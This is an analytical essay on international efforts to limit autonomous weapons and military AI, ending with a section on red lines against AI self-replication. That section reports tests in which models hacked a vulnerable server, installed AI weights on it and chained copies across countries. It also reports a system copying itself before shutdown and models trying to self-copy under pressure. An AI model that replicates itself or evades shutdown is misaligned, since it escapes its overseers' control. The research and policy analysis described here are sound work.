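A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator picks out a truck on its camera feed, and the software cannot choose a target itself, the munition is outside the definition. A munition that homes in on any enemy radar is inside, because the operator chose only a category and the munition selects the particular radar. If a munition offers both modes, it is inside under the chair's reading, even while an operator is choosing the targets. This changes little in practice, since an operator who picks each target is already exercising the judgement the rules require. In the automatic mode, the commander would have to limit the area and the time, for example to keep the munition away from a civilian airport with a similar radar.

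The missile defences on a warship have to react within seconds, so crews can set them to detect, choose and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Such a system meets the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system if it could also shoot down an aircraft with a crew, even though it exists to protect the ship and shooting down a missile usually kills nobody. A defence that could hit only missiles would probably fall outside the definition. The rules would hardly affect a ship's defences, because the targets are military by nature, the area is the space around the ship, and a sailor can turn the system off. Even the ICRC's stricter proposals would allow it.

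The hardest case is a drone that loses its radio link to jamming after an operator has marked a particular vehicle. If the drone flies home, it has not attacked anything. If it follows the marked vehicle and hits it, a person identified and selected the target and the drone only finished the attack. The definition appears to exclude this, since the chair distinguished targets that personnel have determined themselves from a category within which the system chooses. But if the vehicle passes behind a building and the software locks on to a similar one when it comes out, the drone has identified and selected a target itself, perhaps the wrong one. Because the drone was capable of doing this, it met the definition from takeoff.

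The rules would not forbid such an attack simply because the link had failed. Under the December draft, a weapon may have a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of a way for people to deactivate it. A drone that has lost its link could comply by shutting itself down after ten minutes. This makes the rule much easier for armies to accept, because they would not have to choose between keeping a link and giving up the attack. It also means that human control, in the sense of being able to stop the weapon, can end when the operator loses contact.

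In each of these cases, the answer depends on software that an outsider cannot see.

### How states would check

The December draft has no means of verification. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them, train its own operators and investigate its own incidents. The draft encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews, on a voluntary basis and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

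Delegations' accounts of the September report do not suggest that the group added any means of verifying compliance. When the chair presented the report, he listed the definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention inspections, declarations of weapons or a body to hear complaints. In the English transcript, France included "verification measures" in its list of the report's contents. It most likely meant each state's reviews and tests of its own weapons, because no delegation described a way to examine another state's weapons.

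The United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". Such exchanges might show that another army has sensible procedures on paper, but they would not show whether its drones search for new targets when they lose contact.

Humanitarian law often works without inspectors, and the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has none. But if rival states adopted the September text, each would have to take the other's word that it was complying.

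### What each side wants

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. In Russia's view, these weapons can also reduce the harm that war does. Russia accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to decide on the "forms and methods of such control". With that reservation, the principle of human control constrains Russia very little, since no other state could object to how Russia applies it.

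The United States responded more favourably to the September report. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for several more years of work, with more sessions each year and perhaps specialist subgroups. It objects to binding international rules and prefers voluntary commitments, such as the Political Declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. In 2025 it voted against a broader UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States said the new resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

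China has long backed rules in principle while describing their object narrowly. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, it separated "acceptable" autonomous weapons from "unacceptable" ones and gave five traits of the unacceptable kind:

- enough explosive or other force to kill
- no human intervention or control at any point in the task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects, whatever the conditions and targets
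- the ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five traits, the category is almost empty, because few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. The last trait is also a capability, so the list is not limited to autonomy. In September 2026, China welcomed the expert group's report, supported the further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that all sides could accept. It did not say whether the result should be binding.

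Ukraine has reasons both to want and to fear rules on autonomous weapons. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, mentions reports that link these weapons to civilian deaths there (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). But Ukraine's drones have to work through Russian jamming, and a rule that Ukraine kept and Russia broke would leave Ukraine at a serious disadvantage.

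Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that want a binding protocol quickly. Austria argued that the law will weaken if each country interprets it for itself, and that another round of discussion would settle none of the questions still open after ten years. Panama doubted that an expert group that could not negotiate was worth keeping. If the group continued as before, Panama wanted to cut its meetings to five days at most. The ICRC also wants negotiations in 2027. In August it called the draft elements a sufficient basis for them, but the group then weakened the draft and cut some provisions that the ICRC had said must stay. Human Rights Watch considers even the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

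Most states support the seven, although the size of the majority depends on the question asked. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

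The largest majority came on 29 October, when 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and only Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China and Ukraine did not vote against it. "An instrument" need not be a treaty, so governments that disagreed about binding rules could all vote for the resolution.

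### The November conference

A majority of that size cannot decide anything under the CCW's consensus rule. The rule has kept the main military powers participating, which is why India, Japan, South Korea and others want the talks to stay in the CCW. It has also made the convention slow. Its last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

Before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, there were two proposals for the expert group's next mandate. The seven states wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol in 2028. Early in the week, most delegations backed the 2028 date, and about a dozen supported the 2027 one.

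Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, is the fullest account of what followed. Løvold openly favours a treaty but follows the drafts closely. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Under another sentence, the new agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

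On Friday, a new text called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty made several concessions during the night. The protocol became an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

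The expert group therefore has until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and the mandate no longer requires it to prohibit or restrict anything. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could view it pessimistically. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over any binding rule.

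Fear of losing capability does not easily explain Russia's refusal. The two o'clock text did not commit Russia to any particular rule, and Russia could have vetoed any rule that later negotiations produced. Løvold reports hallway talk that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is right, Moscow had ruled out the process before its delegates saw the final wording, and a better definition or a milder list of restrictions would not have changed the result.

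Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one outside the CCW, so that no single country can block it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but it warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, arguing that the CCW's strength is that it brings together states with different security interests and technology. An outside treaty could set a standard and put pressure on governments that stay away. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to join. Their autonomous targeting would then remain subject only to existing humanitarian law and their own policies.

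## Political commitments to human control

Some governments that refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons have publicly promised to keep people in control of military AI. These political commitments are not legally binding, and nobody is responsible for checking whether states keep them. Governments can therefore make them quickly, without first agreeing on every definition. Rivals that reject a limit on autonomy even in this form are unlikely to accept it in a treaty.

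### The Political Declaration

The United States published the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Its 12 practices covered the safety of nuclear weapons, according to Das (2023), in *Modern Warfare*. The final version, published that November, had ten measures and didn't mention nuclear weapons. Two Pentagon advisers, one of whom had helped develop the Declaration, explained each measure in a commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The last column of the table draws partly on their explanations.

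| Measure | What states should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the principles | How, and by when |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | States take on no new legal duties |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications | Oversight of use in the field |
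| D | Minimise unintended bias | Bias that an army builds in on purpose, for example to promote more air-defence officers |
| E | Have the relevant personnel take appropriate care | How much care is appropriate |
| F | Let their own defence staff audit methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Audits by anyone else |
| G | Train the people who use systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias | Whether a person must approve each action |
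| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Which uses are acceptable |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives, and monitor the safety features of those that keep learning | What counts as passing |
| J | Add safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Whether a person or a program does this |

None of the ten measures forbids a capability. They don't limit autonomy either, because none requires a person to approve what a system does. An army could build a drone that picks and attacks its own targets and still follow the Declaration, as long as a general reviews the project, lawyers clear it, engineers test it, commanders train with it and the drone has an off switch. The off switch may even be automatic. Steene and Jenks illustrate measure J with the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which are safer when automated because they react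 much faster than people.

The Declaration treats autonomy as a "spectrum" that involves "a system operating without further human intervention after activation". This covers both a missile that steers itself for ten seconds and a drone that searches for targets for two days. Such a loose definition would have caused trouble in the Geneva talks, but it matters little here because the ten measures apply to every military use of AI, and none becomes stricter as a system becomes more autonomous. Steene and Jenks read the measures as applying even to payroll software.

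The measures could still prevent accidents, since an army that tests its weapons for a defined use and trains its officers in the weapons' limits will probably make fewer mistakes with them. But the United States was already doing much of this. Measure D follows one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles, and Steene and Jenks's example of measure C is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. For the United States, which sponsored the Declaration, it was mainly a way to spread existing American practice.

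### Who endorses the Declaration

Support grew quickly at first. Steene and Jenks counted 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Less than two weeks later, Amber Wang reported 45 in the South China Morning Post, and by March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). TheBlaze noted that year that Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia had not joined. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options, although the Declaration would barely have restricted those options.

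In March 2024, the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". It allowed "any lawful use" of military AI, with no further limits.

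The United States has not rejected the Declaration's contents, however. In Geneva it still prefers voluntary commitments of this kind to binding rules. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and holds commanders accountable for them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees considerable continuity with the Biden administration's rules on accountability. The memorandum also orders a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons, so the reviews behind measure C may change.

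The United States objects more strongly when others set the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Anthropic insisted in contract talks in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. Like Russia in Geneva, the United States seems willing to promise human control as long as it decides for itself what that means.

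### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which has produced a non-binding document. The counts for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the count for the third comes from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

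| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

China refused to endorse the 2024 document mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The 2026 document does not mention nuclear weapons, even though an expert commission set up for the summits had recommended a binding agreement on the subject. China still did not endorse the document.

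REAIM (2026) resembles the Political Declaration, with some additions. It recommends that states keep audit trails, report incidents within their own systems and consider appointing a chief officer for responsible AI. They should also consider crisis communications with other states, and visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". According to the document, AI that advises commanders "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation, the system and the operator's fatigue. This advice is sensible, but a state could cite it to justify almost any arrangement.

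Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), delegates attributed this to tension between the United States and Europe, which made some governments wary of any joint text. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were also uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Russia was absent. Brazil, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had stayed out of the Political Declaration, are not on the Spanish list either. Ukraine is on the list, though it is at war and relies heavily on drones.

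### Why nuclear launch was the easiest case

Two months after China rejected the nuclear wording in Seoul, Xi Jinping accepted similar wording from Joe Biden. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had resisted any public declaration until then, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

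The affirmation required little change from either side. The Biden administration had barred the use of AI to bypass launch procedures a month earlier. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the affirmation as neither a formal agreement nor an exchange of concessions. Each country thought it wise to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever the other did, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce the affirmation.

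Several features of nuclear launch make this commitment possible. Launch is a single, rare decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, so a rule needs no complicated definition. Handing the decision to a machine would gain them little, since it takes minutes rather than fractions of a second and a mistake could destroy their own country. Most importantly, the restraint is worth keeping even if the rival cheats. If China secretly let an AI system launch its missiles, the United States would not be safer for doing the same. In ordinary combat, by contrast, a drone that has to wait for approval is at a disadvantage against an enemy drone that can attack at once. The Lima affirmation is therefore weak evidence that rivals would accept limits on autonomy in such combat.

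The commitment also covers only the last step, the decision to launch. AI can still watch for incoming missiles, interpret the data, propose targets and draft the options that a president sees. The head of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to their mission, according to remarks by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball warned that faster operations may weaken human oversight of launch decisions and of the plans behind them. A president with ten minutes to read one AI-written summary has full authority over the launch but may have little control over the decision.

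In 2025 Mexico introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, RSIS reports. The vote is consistent with RSIS's explanation for the gap in the 2026 summit document, which is that these states want no outside conditions on their arsenals. They may also have objected to the resolution's wider scope, since command and communications include much of the work they are now giving to AI.

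The American side of the affirmation also depends on domestic policy, which the United States can change without China's consent. Trump's June 2026 memorandum replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the source of the ban on using AI to bypass launch procedures. The White House's summary of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The full text or other US rules may well keep the ban, and a president has strong reasons to keep it even if they don't.

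### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two countries made little further progress for more than a year after Lima. Their only formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this, according to AFP. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, had alarmed both governments. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Beijing feared that American firms would keep such tools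 to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

Specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve, and MacCarthy and Schonander discuss three possibilities. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes the two governments can define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and "autonomous military escalation", which would be closer to a limit on autonomy. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either government making its safety measures depend on the other's.

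The dialogue held its first meeting in September 2026, just as Xi arrived in Washington. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (The Business Times (2026), *‘Under human control’*). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The US trade representative, however, reported "no specific new AI developments", and Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, says the two sides had agreed only to discuss the channel.

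An incident channel could make accidents less dangerous, although it does not limit autonomy. If an American drone malfunctioned and fired on a Chinese patrol boat, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel becomes more useful once both sides have promised human control, because each may then assume, unless told otherwise, that a person approved anything the other's weapons do.

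The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed and gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- China's account, also in Thorbecke's article, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Bessent said a day later that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

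Bessent described a vague rule about particular military acts, while China stated a principle about AI in general. China's wording was nearly the same as Xi's in Washington two months earlier, so Beijing may only have been repeating its existing position. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. If Washington later accused Beijing of breaking it, Beijing could truthfully reply that it had never published such a commitment.

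Bessent's words, which AsiaOne printed in full, contain two rules. The first is that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this covers even a warship's automatic defences, which cannot wait for approval. The second applies only to "major" actions. Bessent probably meant the second, because he repeated it when he said that no major operation should be "launched" without human involvement.

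"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war. A drone strike that kills a head of state involves few troops but greatly raises the risk of a wider war. A thousand small attacks could each fall below the threshold even if together they amounted to an offensive. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, because an attack on a power grid may shut down a city without directly killing anyone.

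"Involved" is even looser. The person might choose every target, approve a list that the software has drawn up, watch the attack and be able to stop it, or only give the order to begin. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and 2,000 drones then choose their own targets for two days. The general has complied, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The Geneva draft would at least have the general limit the area, the time and the types of target.

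The leaders also did not specifically define superintelligence when they discussed it in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent seems to use the term for AI in general, but it usually means a system far more able than any person. An army could therefore argue that the term doesn't cover its targeting software.

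This vagueness may have made the understanding possible. The US military used AI more extensively in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, including a system that analysed data and recommended operations, according to Wang (2026) in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*. A loose reading of "involved" or a high threshold for "major" would leave such a system unrestricted. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put a more precise version of the understanding in writing.

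### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to extend the principle of human control beyond the two leading powers and beyond weapons. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

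The choice of forum is an advantage because the G20 includes the United States and, except for Israel, all six countries that TheBlaze listed as missing from the Political Declaration. But Britain will probably have to weaken the text to keep those governments' support. Independent checks look most at risk, because the Political Declaration provides only for audits by a country's own defence staff, and the Shenzhen understanding has no known provision for checks.

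Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Britain may therefore ask other states to accept a principle before it has written that principle into its own law.

### Whether the promises change anything

The main argument for political commitments is that they gradually change what armies regard as normal. The Declaration's sponsors called it the "beginning of a process" that would lead to strong international norms. Officers who have to test a weapon and define its uses develop habits that can outlast the minister who signed the document. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn add the practical argument that armies want to learn how to use AI safely, and that summits let them share methods while the UN's negotiations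 move slowly. Horowitz and Kahn want medium-sized powers to continue the summits without worrying much about whether Washington and Beijing take part.

That could help the countries involved, but it wouldn't restrain the rivals. TheBlaze quoted a critic in 2024 who similarly said that the countries with the most worrying military uses of AI had stayed out of the Declaration. The states that did sign often already agreed with its contents, so a long list of endorsers may show that many armies share the same views rather than that any of them changed its behavior.

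The American record is the best evidence that states can abandon these promises with little consequence. Within three years, the United States launched the Declaration, let its working groups lapse and declined to endorse a summit document similar to two it had endorsed before. It faced no obvious penalty. China endorsed the first summit document but neither of the next two, also without visible penalty.

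Governments evidently expect a public promise to cause them some trouble later, perhaps because allies, courts or voters will quote it back to them. Fifty of the 85 countries in A Coruña would not immediately sign even a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Some refusals in A Coruña probably had more to do with relations with Washington than with AI, so they show only that signing has political drawbacks, not that a signature would restrain an army in wartime.

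Better evidence would come from what armies do after their governments make these commitments. Endorsers of the Declaration promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. If a government reported that it had delayed a weapon that failed a review, or had limited what a drone could do without human approval after testing it, that would suggest the Declaration had some effect. For the Shenzhen understanding, the equivalent would be an order telling commanders which operations count as major and who must approve them. Each government could issue such an order without waiting for the other, and publishing it would reveal little about its weapons' capabilities.

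## Self-replication and unsupervised agents

The Geneva talks and the promises of human control mostly concern armies, but self-replicating models and unsupervised agents come mainly from private companies. Scientists, campaigners and the companies themselves have written the best-known proposals for restricting them.

### The proposed red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and drew up a list of "red lines" for AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. This red line covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

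The words "be able to" make the line on copying a restriction on what an AI system could do, so a model might violate it without ever having copied itself. Another line in the same statement restricts only what systems actually do, forbidding them to "take actions" that unduly increase their power. On a looser reading of the line on copying, a model is not "able" to copy itself if its owner keeps the necessary files out of its reach. States drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two readings because they would require very different sacrifices.

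A later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, comes closer to regulating behaviour. It calls for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems "will not cross" lines such as those from Beijing. But this changes little if a system crosses a line just by having the ability.

The scientists presented the Beijing list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials' response is encouraging, but it does not commit them to anything.

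The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. Its organisers' announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The letter does not demand any particular red line but suggests a ban on autonomous replication as a possible one, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* summarises the proposal as saying that AI should not replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. The Call therefore leaves governments to decide whether to restrict the ability to replicate, the act of replication or the people responsible.

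The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from red lines on harmful behaviour by AI systems. Its example of harmful behaviour is "unauthorized self-replication". The word "unauthorized" makes this a rule about delegated authority, since the same copying would be acceptable with permission.

### Three possible rules

| Rule | Who breaks it, and when | Kind of limit |
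|---|---|---|
| No system that could replicate | A developer, by building a model with the necessary skills | Capability |
| No system that does replicate | The system's operator, once an unapproved copy is running on another machine | Autonomy |
| No one who lets a system replicate | Anyone who orders it, or who carelessly gives a system the means to do it | Autonomy |

Suppose a company trains a model that can install almost any software on almost any server. The model could also install a copy of itself, so the company breaks a ban on the ability to self-replicate as soon as training ends. The company breaks a ban on the act of self-replication only if the model makes an unapproved copy. If the rule is a duty on people, the company breaks it by giving the model access to its own files and an open internet connection, even if the model never uses them to copy itself.

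A ban on self-replication itself is hard to enforce once copies are spreading, because someone has to find and disable every one. A duty on people is more useful for prevention because governments can enforce it before anything has escaped.

### What the tests found

A language model consists largely of "weights", the numbers it learned in training. To replicate, an AI system has to get its weights and the surrounding software onto another machine, or into a separate space on the same one, and run them.

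Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two models that anyone can download could replicate themselves, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave each model a command line and a program that prompted it to plan three steps ahead. They put the system's own files in its working folder and told it to replicate itself on the same device. In ten trials each, Alibaba's model produced a separate, working copy nine times and Meta's did so five times. Neither model refused. In three of its failures, Meta's model did not identify what a copy needed. In another failed trial, a system shut down the program that was running its own model.

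Pan and colleagues concluded that both systems had crossed a red line that OpenAI and Google thought was still far off. But their test was much easier than the dangerous scenario they describe. The systems had a direct order to replicate, permission to use the machine and enough computing power for two copies. They did not have to pay for a computer, break into one or avoid detection. Pan and colleagues also got a system to copy itself just before a shutdown, but only after they added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate.

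The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025, a benchmark that tests the parts of self-replication separately: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. Given ten attempts, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient measure, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from late 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

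The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends testing the whole task at once because earlier evaluations of sub-tasks had missed what systems could already do. Either method can overstate what a model can do. A model may pass every sub-task but fail to combine them, or it may complete the whole task only because the researchers removed the difficult parts.

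Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that earlier tests of replication gave the agent access to the target machine. Their test included gaining access, which is one of the difficult parts of replication. The agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a complete AI system on it and confirm that the copy answered questions. The table gives some of their results, with refusals counted as failures in the last column.

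| Model | Trials | Trials without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
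| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download, copied themselves. In a separate experiment, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a rented computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human intervention.

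The targets were still easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with suitable chips, which an escaped model would have to find for itself. Outside the test, if a share p of attempts succeeds and each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves n × p successors on average, so the number of copies grows only if n × p is above 1. With a success rate of 19%, each copy needs at least six attempts. At 6%, the rate Air and colleagues found at the third machine in a chain, it needs 17. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without stopping every copy, if they make servers hard enough to enter or find the copies soon enough.

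These tests measure whether a system can replicate when someone tells it to. There is less evidence on whether it would do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. Refusals also show that what a model can do differs from what it does. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, although it completed the task in a third of the others. It may have refused in some of those trials because of the break-in rather than the copying.

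Companies now give self-replication less weight than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stronger safeguards. It reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so test results no longer delay a release. If these companies had strictly banned the ability, they might have been unable to release some of their recent models.

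### What each rule would cost

A ban on the ability to replicate would limit AI capability substantially, because replication relies on ordinary skills. The Fudan systems copied themselves by exploring a computer, moving files, starting a model server and fixing errors. A developer could train a model to refuse to copy itself, but the skills would remain. States could also do little about models that already have the ability, since people around the world have downloaded them.

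Premise 2, that restricting autonomy leaves intact most of what rivals compete for, is much closer to true for a ban on the act of self-replication. Armies and intelligence services would lose the most, since they could use a self-replicating model as a weapon that adapts to each network it enters. Self-spreading malicious software is already common, and states that use it may not want to give up a better version.

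Premise 1, that states can define autonomy apart from capability, also holds, but the drafters would have to define "copy" carefully. Agents routinely start other agents to share their work. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A ban that covered these helpers would cost companies a great deal and achieve little, since the helpers run on machines whose owners have agreed to them. A workable rule could forbid copies only on machines whose owners have not agreed.

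The word "itself" is also too narrow. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model on another machine, it did not copy itself, and the Qwen model was weaker, so even the Beijing wording on systems of "similar or greater abilities" would not clearly apply. But the Qwen model could go on to copy itself, so the rule should cover any AI system capable of further replication.

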